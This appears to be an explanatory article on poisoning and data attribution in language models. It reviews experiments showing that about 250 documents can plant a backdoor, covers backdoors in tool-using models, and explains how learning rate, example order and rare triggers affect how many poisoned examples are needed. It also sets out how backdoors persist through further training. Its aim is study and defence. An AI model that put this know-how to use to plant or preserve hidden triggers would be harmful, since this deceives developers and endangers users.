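# Using sample-count experiments to tell whether a few training examples or many cause a model's behavior

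## What does it mean for a few training examples to be responsible for a behavior?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it acquires most of its behavior from the examples on which its developers train it. In a sample-count experiment, researchers train several copies of a model on different numbers of examples of one kind, then measure how often some behavior appears. They want to know whether the behavior comes from a handful of examples that somebody could find and delete, or depends on so much of the data that removing any handful would make no difference. The answer matters to an attacker who controls a few web pages and to a developer who hopes to filter an unwanted behavior out of a corpus.

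### Stages of training and kinds of behavior

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large general corpus, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller, more selective dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Retraining means running one of these stages again from the same starting point with altered data. If the new model behaves differently, the altered data is probably the reason, although two runs on identical data can also differ by chance.

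A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted one with as few as 250 documents. Their model writes gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. A common measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behavior. A disposition is a tendency that appears across many unrelated prompts without a trigger, such as giving harmful advice. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as the bad medical advice and insecure code used in *Concept Influence*.

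Target examples are the training examples that teach the behavior under study. In a study of poisoning, where somebody plants harmful data, they are the poisoned examples. All the other training data is background data. Researchers can state the dose of target examples as a count or as a share of all the training data, and the same count can be a different share for different models. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens (words or fragments of words) for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. A count can refer to exposures or to unique examples. Ten documents read once each and one document read ten times both give ten exposures, but the second case has only one unique example. Diversity is how much the target examples differ in topic, format or task, and studies measure it in different ways. A dose-response curve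 plots the behavior's strength or frequency against the amount of target data.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

Suppose that ten documents in a corpus of a million state the same invented fact in slightly different words, and that any one of them is enough to make the model repeat it. If we delete any one of the ten and retrain, the model still repeats the fact. Measuring each document's contribution by deleting it alone would therefore show no effect for any of them, even though the model repeats the fact only because the ten were in the corpus.

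A set of examples is sufficient if adding it to the background data produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it before retraining eliminates the behavior. Each of the ten documents is a sufficient set by itself, while a necessary set has to include all ten. More generally, as long as extra target examples never weaken the behavior, a necessary set must contain at least one member of every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would bring the behavior back. Researchers therefore have to remove more examples when the data contains more sufficient sets that don't overlap.

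Deleting one example at a time is nevertheless the classic way to measure its importance. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces this leave-one-out method to Cook and Weisberg in 1982 and notes that it requires training *n* + 1 models for *n* examples. Most researchers therefore compute influence scores, which estimate one example's contribution without retraining the model. Redundant examples are as much a problem for these estimates as for the exact method. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) warned of clusters in which removing one example would hardly change the model but removing all of them would change it.

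Bai and Zhi (2026) analyze the extreme case in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* In their idealized model, training examples fall into groups of interchangeable members, and one member has the same effect as its whole group. Once every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out value of every example is exactly zero. They compare this with the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over every order of adding the examples, and which gives each of *m* interchangeable examples 1/*m* of the group's value. Each of the ten documents would get a tenth whether the model needed only one of them to learn the fact or all ten, so the Shapley value alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

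Near-duplicates in real data show the same effect in a weaker form. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand records were unique, and the other 500 came in groups of five near-identical versions. Leaving a record out of training raised the model's loss on it, a measure of prediction error, by an average of 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely, scoring 0.363 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap, compared with 0.070 for unique records.

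The records whose measured influence was about three times lower were about five times easier to extract. The five versions were only partly redundant. If they had been perfectly interchangeable, a record would have mattered only in the one run in sixteen that contained none of the other four, and its influence would have fallen about sixteenfold rather than threefold.

### Concentrated, redundant and cumulative causes

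A simple threshold model sorts out the possibilities. Let the corpus hold *n* interchangeable target examples, and let the behavior appear whenever at least *k* of them are present. Any *k* examples then form a sufficient set, and to stop the behavior one must delete *n* − *k* + 1. For a corpus of a million documents:

| Case | Target documents (*n*) | Enough for the behavior (*k*) | Deletions that stop it |
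|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated cause | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Redundant distributed cause | 200,000 | 10 | 199,991 |
| Cumulative distributed cause | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,001 |

A concentrated cause is a set of training examples that is small relative to the stated corpus and is both sufficient and necessary for the behavior. The ten documents in the example qualify as a group, even though no single one is necessary. A cause is distributed if the behavior survives the removal of any small set. A distributed cause is redundant if many small sets are sufficient and none is necessary, and cumulative if no small set is sufficient. Deleting a few hundred documents and seeing no change doesn't distinguish the two, but an attacker could plant a redundant cause with a few documents and would need a great deal of text to plant a cumulative one.

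This division into three cases is the reference's own, and real behaviors fit it less neatly than the table suggests. Behaviors usually come in degrees, so "abolishes" needs a cutoff, such as the rate in a model trained on the background data alone. The threshold *k* may also rise as the background data grows. The three cases also leave out behaviors that no small set of documents can produce but that deleting a small set can stop. If a behavior needed 199,990 of the 200,000 documents, deleting any eleven would stop it. It would be odd to hold those eleven responsible, since deleting any other eleven would have the same effect.

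The closest published counterpart is *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026), which sets *z*ᵢ = 1 when group *i* of the training data is present and *z*ᵢ = 0 when it is absent. If every group is necessary for a correct answer and none is sufficient alone, the outcome is the product *z*₁*z*₂…*z*ₙ. If any one of several interchangeable groups is enough, as with the ten documents, the outcome is 1 − (1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)…(1 − *z*ₙ).

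Neither expression is a sum of fixed contributions, so a method that adds up one score per example will misjudge both. Heidari and colleagues measured this error on a reasoning task they had designed to contain such dependencies, training a separate model on each of many subsets of 24 data groups. When predicting the outcome on unseen subsets, an additive predictor had a normalized squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.07 for their best model, which allows for interactions. The advantage was smaller on a less contrived task, in which they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on facts about sport and music. There, the additive predictor explained 58 percent of the variance and a single interaction model explained 67 percent.

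### Small compared with what?

Whether a set of training examples is small depends on the corpus it is compared with. A fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples is 100 percent of the fine-tuning data, but less than 0.0002 percent of the size of the pretraining corpus that Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) analyzed in *LMD3*, which has about 3.5 billion text sequences.

Whether a behavior has a concentrated cause can depend on which corpus the examples are measured against. Deleting all 6,000 fine-tuning examples removes anything that fine-tuning introduced, because it leaves only the pretrained model. Those examples are a small part of everything the model was trained on, so by that measure the cause is concentrated. This result is almost automatic, and it doesn't show whether a few hundred of the 6,000 were responsible. Within the fine-tuning set, the cause can look much less concentrated.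 In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), deleting the 20 percent of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 45 to about 40 percent. A claim that "a small set" caused a behavior therefore needs to specify which corpus the set is small relative to.

### Where the question comes from

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the name "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief, stated informally, that one can attribute specific behaviors of a model to a specific set of training examples. They add that this depends on a critical assumption, usually unstated, that the set is small relative to the whole corpus. Without that assumption the hypothesis would be close to trivial, since the entire corpus is always responsible for whatever the model learned from it. Their own work drops the assumption and tests whether the density of training data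 around a test question predicts performance, so a very large number of loosely similar texts can matter.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) build the assumption into their method in *STRIDE*, which estimates influence from measurements on subsets of the training data. Their largest setting has 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples, so infinitely many ways of assigning influence fit the measurements. To choose one, the method assumes that only a small fraction of the corpus matters for any given prediction, and it penalizes those that spread influence widely. Dagli and colleagues report that influence did concentrate on few examples in the datasets they checked. But a method that penalizes long lists of influential examples tends to return short ones, so a short list is weak evidence that few examples were responsible. Their claim also concerns single predictions, whereas a disposition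 shows up across many predictions.

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would flip a text classifier's prediction on one input. They estimated how much removing each example would change the predicted probability, ranked the examples, and added up the estimates from the top until the total was enough to push the prediction across the decision threshold. They then updated the model as though those examples had been deleted, estimated again, and looked for a smaller set within the first. Finally, they actually deleted the set and retrained the model.

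The results depended heavily on the task. For movie reviews, the procedure found a set for nearly 80 percent of test inputs, and retraining confirmed the flip for 72 to 78 percent of all inputs, depending on how the classifier represented the text. For graded student essays, it found a set for only 9 to 12 percent. When it found a set, the average size ranged from 134 to 569 examples across five datasets, roughly 1 to 4 percent of the training data. In one case, the classifier had wrongly marked a film review as negative, and removing a single superficially similar negative review from the training data would have reversed the decision.

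These are necessary sets for individual predictions, and the method does not carry over easily to language models. Yang and colleagues used only regularized logistic regression, a simple convex classifier with one best solution, for which influence estimates are well behaved. They point out that removing any one of several different sets might flip the same prediction, and that with a randomized training method the set could depend on the random seed. The search adds up individual influence estimates, so it can fail even when a small set exists. They did not test whether adding such a set to other data would produce the original prediction.

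### Adding examples and removing them

Researchers can change the training data in two basic ways, and Dagli and colleagues call observing the effect of either one the gold standard for attribution. In an adding experiment, researchers hold the background data fixed, mix in increasing numbers of target examples, and train a model at each number. This tests which sets of examples are sufficient to produce the behavior. If the behavior appears at 250 examples, then those 250 are sufficient with that background data, and the smallest sufficient set has at most 250 examples. To conclude that target examples are also necessary, researchers must assume that nothing in the background data teaches the same behavior. That assumption is safe for a trigger phrase the experimenters invented, but not for a disposition such as flattery, which ordinary web text could also teach.

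A removing experiment tests whether a chosen set of examples is necessary by deleting it from the full data and retraining. If the behavior vanishes, but survives when researchers delete random sets of the same size, the chosen set was necessary. If the behavior persists, that set was not necessary, but another set of the same size might have been. There are far too many possible sets to try, so researchers choose candidates using influence scores or similar estimates, which are least reliable where examples are redundant. A removing experiment also cannot distinguish a redundant cause from a cumulative one. To do that, researchers have to add a small set to data that does not produce the behavior and see whether the behavior appears.

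The examples whose removal would affect a model most are often not the ones it would learn most from. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) compared two criteria for selecting examples. The first selects those whose removal would make a prediction most uncertain, and the second selects those that would reduce uncertainty most if the model trained on nothing else. On a set of small photographs, the removal criterion retrieved planted backdoor examples almost perfectly but was markedly worse at choosing a small training set. Several standard influence methods chose worse training sets than random selection did. When a classifier trained on only 1 percent of the images, its accuracy was 35.3 percent with images chosen by the second criterion, 30.8 percent with random images, and 15.7 percent with images chosen by the influence method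 TRAK. Much of the shortfall arose because the influence methods picked too many images from some categories and too few from others. Training on a set alone is also a harsher test than adding it to background data, because the model may already have learned most of what the behavior requires from that data.

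## How was it shown that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by adding a fixed number of documents to the pretraining corpus, however large the corpus was. They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. Researchers who studied pretraining poisoning used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack because they are trained on more text. At 0.1 percent, a typical figure, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents to poison the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the study.

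### Pretraining from scratch

The main experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether the amount of clean text mattered when model size stayed the same. This made 24 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

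Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Each document had a different random ending and each model read each document once, so the number of unique examples equaled the number of exposures. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

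They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it on a model straight out of pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model not yet trained to refuse will often comply without the backdoor.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training data fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

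Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, published curves that show how close to constant the number of documents needed was. With 500 documents, models of all four sizes followed almost the same path through training and ended with perplexity increases between about 355 and 460. With 250 documents, they differed more. The smallest model started to produce gibberish only about three-quarters of the way through training and finished at about 240, while the other three finished between about 400 and 520.

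The increase began after the 2-billion-parameter model had read roughly 110 poisoned documents, the two largest models 140 to 150, and the smallest 190. The model with the least background data needed the most poisoned documents, the opposite of what would happen if background data diluted the poison. The 250-document dose was only one of those the researchers tested. For this behavior and training recipe, the smallest number that would work is probably between 100 and 250, and it varies a little from model to model.

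The main comparison is weakened by the fact that model size and background data grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so greater size could have offset greater dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the usual text separate the two effects. In those runs, the gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus. But they cover only a fourfold range of background data, in models of 2 billion parameters or fewer. The smaller experiments that Souly and colleagues ran alongside cover a wider range at a fixed model size.

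### Language switching and fine-tuning

For the next set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available models. Its developers released checkpoints, copies saved at many points during pretraining, from which anyone can continue training. The researchers gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more specific change than producing gibberish, because the model has to keep writing coherent text.

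Starting from the halfway checkpoint, the researchers trained on 300 more batches, where a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update. They poisoned between 0.1 and 5 percent of the examples, depending on the run. When they plotted attack success against the number of poisoned examples trained on so far, the runs fell close to a single curve. To reach the same number of poisoned examples, a run at 0.1 percent had to train on about fifty times as much text as a run at 5 percent.

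They also started from three different checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, all three reached a high success rate after four such batches, even though the last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

The fine-tuning experiments had the widest range of background data. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that already refuses harmful requests, and trained it to comply with them when the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless instructions. They varied the whole dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, fine-tuned five models at each setting and reported the median. With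 the same starting model throughout, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the background data grew about a hundredfold.

The backdoor was also selective. Souly and colleagues checked one model in detail, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. When they replaced the trigger with a similar-looking phrase, the model refused 93 percent of the requests.

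They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and the reason is hard to establish because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. For the language-switching backdoor, the success rate passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Because of the cost, they ran most settings only once at the largest dataset size.

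A separate group soon obtained a similar number. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to begin their answer with a particular word whenever the trigger appeared. In datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the rate of this behavior rose to nearly 100 percent between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo also had a threshold of about 50. The models needed about 150 when every training prompt was harmless and the test prompts therefore resembled the training data less. These independent training runs support the original finding, but Tan and colleagues borrowed much of the original study's design and worked at the same scale or below.

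### The fitted equations

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that would predict the attack success rate from the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple mathematical operations for one that fits the data. For the Llama experiment it returned

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, *n* is the total number of fine-tuning examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. The first 0.86 is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as *β* grows, and the second sets how fast it gets there. With no poisoned examples, the exponent is −1 and the predicted success rate is 0.86/*n*, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.86, moving it closer to zero and *n* raised to that exponent closer to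 1.

To find the number needed for 80 percent success, set ASR to 0.8 and divide both sides by 0.86, which gives

*n*^(−0.86^*β*) = 0.930

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging,

0.86^*β* = 0.0723 / ln *n*

For *n* = 1,000, ln *n* is 6.91, so 0.86^*β* must equal 0.0105 and *β* is about 30. For *n* = 100,000, ln *n* is 11.51, so 0.86^*β* must equal 0.0063 and *β* is about 34. A hundred times more data raises the required number of poisoned examples by between three and four, while the share of the data that must be poisoned falls from 3 percent to 0.034 percent. The required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so squaring the size of the dataset would add fewer than five examples.

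For language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo, the search returned a similar equation with no separate ceiling:

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

The same steps give about 32 examples at *n* = 1,000 and 37 at *n* = 100,000, fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues report for the same experiment. At 50 poisoned examples and *n* = 1,000, the equation predicts a 97 percent success rate, but the measured rate was at most about 80 percent.

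Rounding may be responsible. A base of 0.94 would round to the published 0.9, and because the equation raises the base to the power *β*, a small change in the base changes the result a lot.

| Total examples (*n*) | Llama equation | GPT-3.5 equation as published | GPT-3.5 equation with 0.94 for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 63 |

The table lists how many poisoned examples each version needs for 80 percent success. With 0.94, that number falls inside the measured range of 50 to 90. This is only a guess about the cause, and the measured range is a better guide than the equation for this experiment.

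The Llama equation is also flawed. It cannot predict a success rate above 86 percent, yet the model the researchers examined in detail reached 96 percent. A third equation, for Pythia, omits *n*. It gives 80 percent success when *β* is about 3.2, which makes sense only if *β* in this equation counts fully poisoned batches rather than single examples.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions behave similarly over the range they tested. Adding or dropping a few data points, or allowing the program different operations, can produce a different equation. Their rule for choosing among candidate equations also favored ones that contained the dataset size, so its presence in the two fine-tuning equations is not evidence that it matters. The equations are a fair summary of how weakly the requirement depended on *n* between 1,000 and 100,000, but a poor basis for predicting the requirement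 when *n* is a billion.

### What moves the number

Other features of training changed the required number much more than the amount of background data did. The clearest example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model. In the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 examples in total, Souly and colleagues lowered the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. The number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90. Lower learning rates also required more poisoned examples on Llama. A count such as 250 therefore depends on the training setup as well as the behavior.

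The order of the examples also mattered. In the Llama runs described so far, the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples in at random. When they put all the poisoned examples first, training on the harmless examples that followed removed most of the backdoor. After 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had been used.

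Placing all the poisoned examples at the end of training worked well with 100 or more but failed with 20. This surprised the researchers, because 20 at the start had been enough to leave a backdoor that survived some clean training. They suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data first made the behavior harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation. In support, a late attack needed fewer poisoned examples when the total number of training examples was 1,000 than when it was 10,000. So when the poisoned examples came last, more harmless data raised the number of them needed. The near-constant number holds for poisoned examples scattered through the data, which is also the more likely case for documents that an attacker posts on the web.

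The effect of the poisoned examples' order can depend on the learning rate, which many developers lower as training proceeds. When Souly and colleagues lowered it during fine-tuning, poisoned examples placed at the end had little effect, because each update was very small by then. Lowering it barely changed the results when the poisoned examples were scattered randomly.

The density of poisoned examples within a batch had a smaller effect. In the Pythia experiments, the researchers filled 10, 25 or 50 percent of each poisoned batch with poisoned examples, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. At a given density, the spacing of the batches did not change the number of poisoned examples needed, but higher densities required more.

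They hypothesize that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing many poisoned examples into one batch uses them all in a single update. The runs with fully poisoned batches fit this hypothesis. Four batches of 1,024 sequences were enough to plant the backdoor. They contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, a very large number compared with the other experiments, but produced only four updates. A few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so density probably matters little to a realistic attack.

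### A higher threshold in *SilentCall*

All the behaviors so far are simple, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones need more data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in a tool-using model, which can operate other software. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model showed the planted behavior on at least 90 percent of triggered prompts.

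The backdoor was installed in 63 of the 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half of the training data, and success became common from about 1,000. Each model went through its data twice, so 750 unique examples meant 1,500 exposures. This is more than ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed for fine-tuning. The two studies differ in behavior, model, learning rate and criterion for success, so the gap cannot be attributed to the behavior's complexity alone. But it does show that there is no single number of examples, such as 250, that every backdoor requires.

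Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count matters and the share does not. The first half of this is better supported than the second. They argue that success shows no steady trend when they group the runs by the poisoned share of the data:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs with the backdoor installed |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
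| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 |

The success rate rises from zero to 100 percent as the share of poisoned examples increases, except for one dip from 46 to 35 percent in a group of only 17 runs. The rise is unsurprising because the number of benign examples varied only fourfold, and runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher share of them too.

The cutoff at 750 poisoned examples is better evidence that the count matters, because runs below it failed with nearly half their data poisoned, while two runs above it succeeded with 15 to 25 percent poisoned. However, runs on smaller datasets also made fewer updates, so some of the failures at high shares may have come from too little training. A run with 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples made about 100 updates, compared with about 260 for a run with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 benign examples.

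Chance strongly affected the results near the boundary. At one setting, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent. Two of the four missed the 90 percent criterion despite having more than twice the minimum number of poisoned examples. Their training loss did not reveal this, as all four runs finished within 0.007 of each other. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to estimate a success probability for any single setting, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 93 percent.

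Planting the behavior required a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the balance between poisoned and benign examples clearly affected whether the behavior stayed tied to its trigger. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the planted behavior on at most 2 percent of untriggered prompts. Where they did, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. In the installed models with the fewest benign examples, the median rate on untriggered prompts was 94 percent, which is too high for the behavior to count as a backdoor in the sense used here.

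### Scale and persistence

No one appears to have published a replication of the pretraining result in models with more than 13 billion parameters. In the most closely related later work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. They write that confirming their results at the scale of commercial models would take a larger pretraining budget than they had.

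Researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, and attack success rose with model size in every configuration. This suggests that in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, the size of the larger models may have helped offset the greater dilution of the poisoned documents. If so, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor might not stay constant for a small model trained on an enormous corpus. Souly and colleagues tested at most about 40 tokens per parameter, double the usual ratio.

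Most of the success rates above are for models tested immediately after poisoning, and developers rarely release a model in that state. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Different ways of mixing in the poisoned examples had all produced nearly perfect success at first, but the resulting backdoors faded at different speeds. The number of poisoned examples is therefore not enough to predict how long a backdoor lasts.

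Training directed against the behavior weakened the backdoor faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly. About 100 of these examples brought attack success below 30 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been poisoned with 90 or 180 examples. In Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. The test favored the defender, who knew which behavior to train against. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a finished assistant.

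Hu and colleagues did follow a backdoor through post-training on clean data, using a more complex behavior, an action by a tool-using model. After post-training, their 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1 percent of its pretraining data poisoned, still showed the behavior on 10.5 or 92.7 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the kind of trigger. This measure is generous because they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the behavior.

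But 0.1 percent of that corpus is about 500,000 documents. They also tried much smaller amounts for the trigger with the lower success rate. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data, the finished model showed the behavior on only 1.4 percent of prompts, and with 50,000 documents it did so on 0.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the higher rate with fewer documents is probably noise. The backdoor barely worked with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed for gibberish, although these documents were much shorter and the two sets held similar numbers of tokens. Since the corpus was always the same size, these runs can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents was too low.

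## Why does the count matter for some behaviors and the share for others?

One explanation for the near-constant number is that the background data does nothing to stop a backdoor from forming. A trigger phrase that an attacker invented almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned examples, however many clean documents are added. A disposition, by contrast, shows on ordinary prompts, and much of the background data consists of ordinary responses to similar prompts, so adding more of it trains the model against the disposition. On this explanation, the share matters for behaviors that the background data trains against, and the count matters for the rest.

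### A toy model

The following toy model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a model shows the planted behavior after the trigger. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), express the same probability on a scale without upper or lower limits. Assume that each poisoned example raises the log-odds by a fixed step *s* and that no other example changes them. After *n* poisoned examples,

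ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *z*₀ + *sn*

where *z*₀ is the starting value. If the behavior starts out at 1 in 10,000, *z*₀ is about −9.2. With a step of 0.05, 100 poisoned examples bring the log-odds to −4.2, a probability of 1.5 percent, and 250 bring them to 3.3, or 96 percent. The size of the corpus does not appear in the equation. These results resemble the thresholds that Souly and colleagues found, but only because we can set the step to any size we like.

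Now take away the trigger. Suppose that a share *ε* of the training examples answer a certain kind of prompt with the planted behavior, and the rest answer the same kind of prompt normally. Training penalizes a language model for giving a low probability to the answer in the data, and the average penalty is

−*ε* ln *p* − (1 − *ε*) ln(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *p* = *ε*, so the model shows the behavior as often as it appears in the data.

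| Total training examples | Rate after a trigger, 250 target examples | Rate on shared prompts, 250 target examples | Target examples for an 80% rate, with a trigger | Target examples for an 80% rate, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 2.5% | 212 | 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 0.025% | 212 | 800,000 |

The same reasoning would explain why the ratio of poisoned to benign examples in *SilentCall* affected how often the behavior appeared on prompts without the trigger. The benign examples had no trigger, so they counteracted the behavior only on such prompts.

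### What the toy model leaves out

Real models forget. Suppose that each training example erases a small fraction *δ* of whatever the poisoned examples have added to the log-odds so far. If *n* poisoned examples are spread evenly through *N* examples in total, the increase that remains at the end is

*sn* · (1 − *e*^(−*δN*)) / (*δN*)

When *δN* is much smaller than 1, the second factor is close to 1 and only the count matters. When *δN* is large, the expression approaches (*s*/*δ*) · (*n*/*N*), which depends only on the share. At *δN* = 1, an attacker needs 58 percent more poisoned examples than without forgetting, and at *δN* = 10 about ten times as many. So even a backdoor that nothing opposes should depend on the share once training lasts long enough. The near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found would mean their models forgot slowly over the range they tested. Their Pythia backdoors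 did fade slowly when training continued on clean text.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, is one cause of forgetting. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives enough training details to estimate its strength. The paper's model with 774 million parameters was trained for about 126,000 updates, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.000383 to a tenth of that. By the end, weight decay alone would have shrunk a parameter change made at the start to about 7 percent of its original size. By the formula above, decay at that rate would almost triple the number of poisoned examples needed. This estimate is rough because the log-odds of a deep network do not shrink at the same rate as its parameters.

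The toy model also assumes that two prompts are either the same or entirely separate. Language models generalize between prompts, so training on harmless conversations can weaken a triggered behavior even when the conversations don't involve it. The target examples for a disposition also rarely answer the same prompts as the background data. For example, insecure code answers programming requests, which a model can distinguish from questions about dinner. The model could fit all its training data by behaving badly on programming requests and well on questions about dinner. The prediction *p* = *ε* holds only where the model cannot tell from the prompt which kind of answer to expect.

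### A classifier with adjustable opposition

In a simpler system, the effect of opposition can be worked out exactly. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyze a linear classifier that sorts data points into two classes. An attacker takes a share *φ* of the data points, all from one class, shifts each by a trigger of strength *α*, and labels them as the other class. Flynn and colleagues derive how strongly the classifier then responds to the trigger. When *φ* is small and the trigger lies along a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, their formula for squared-error loss simplifies to approximately

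response = *Kφα* / (*φα*² + *v* + *λ*/*τ*)

Here *v* is how much the clean data varies along the trigger's direction, *λ* is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, similar to weight decay, and *K* and *τ* are constants set by the rest of the problem. Both *v* and *λ*/*τ* reduce the response. When they are much larger than *φα*², the response is proportional to the poisoned share *φ*, but when they are much smaller, *φ* cancels and the response is close to *K*/*α*.

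The most damaging trigger is therefore one in the direction where the clean data varies least. According to Flynn and colleagues, the classifier has little signal there to counter the attack. They found the same pattern in a deep network they trained on two categories of small photographs, with 5 percent of the data poisoned. A phrase that never occurs in clean text is an extreme case, because *v* is zero and only the penalty counteracts it.

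This supports the idea that opposition makes the share matter, but not the claim that an unopposed behavior requires a fixed count. Flynn and colleagues set the amount of poison as a fraction throughout and analyze a classifier trained until its loss is as low as possible. Most pretraining runs use each document about once and stop well before the loss gets that low, so the number of poisoned documents in those runs limits how much the model can learn from them.

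### Mixtures of good and bad advice

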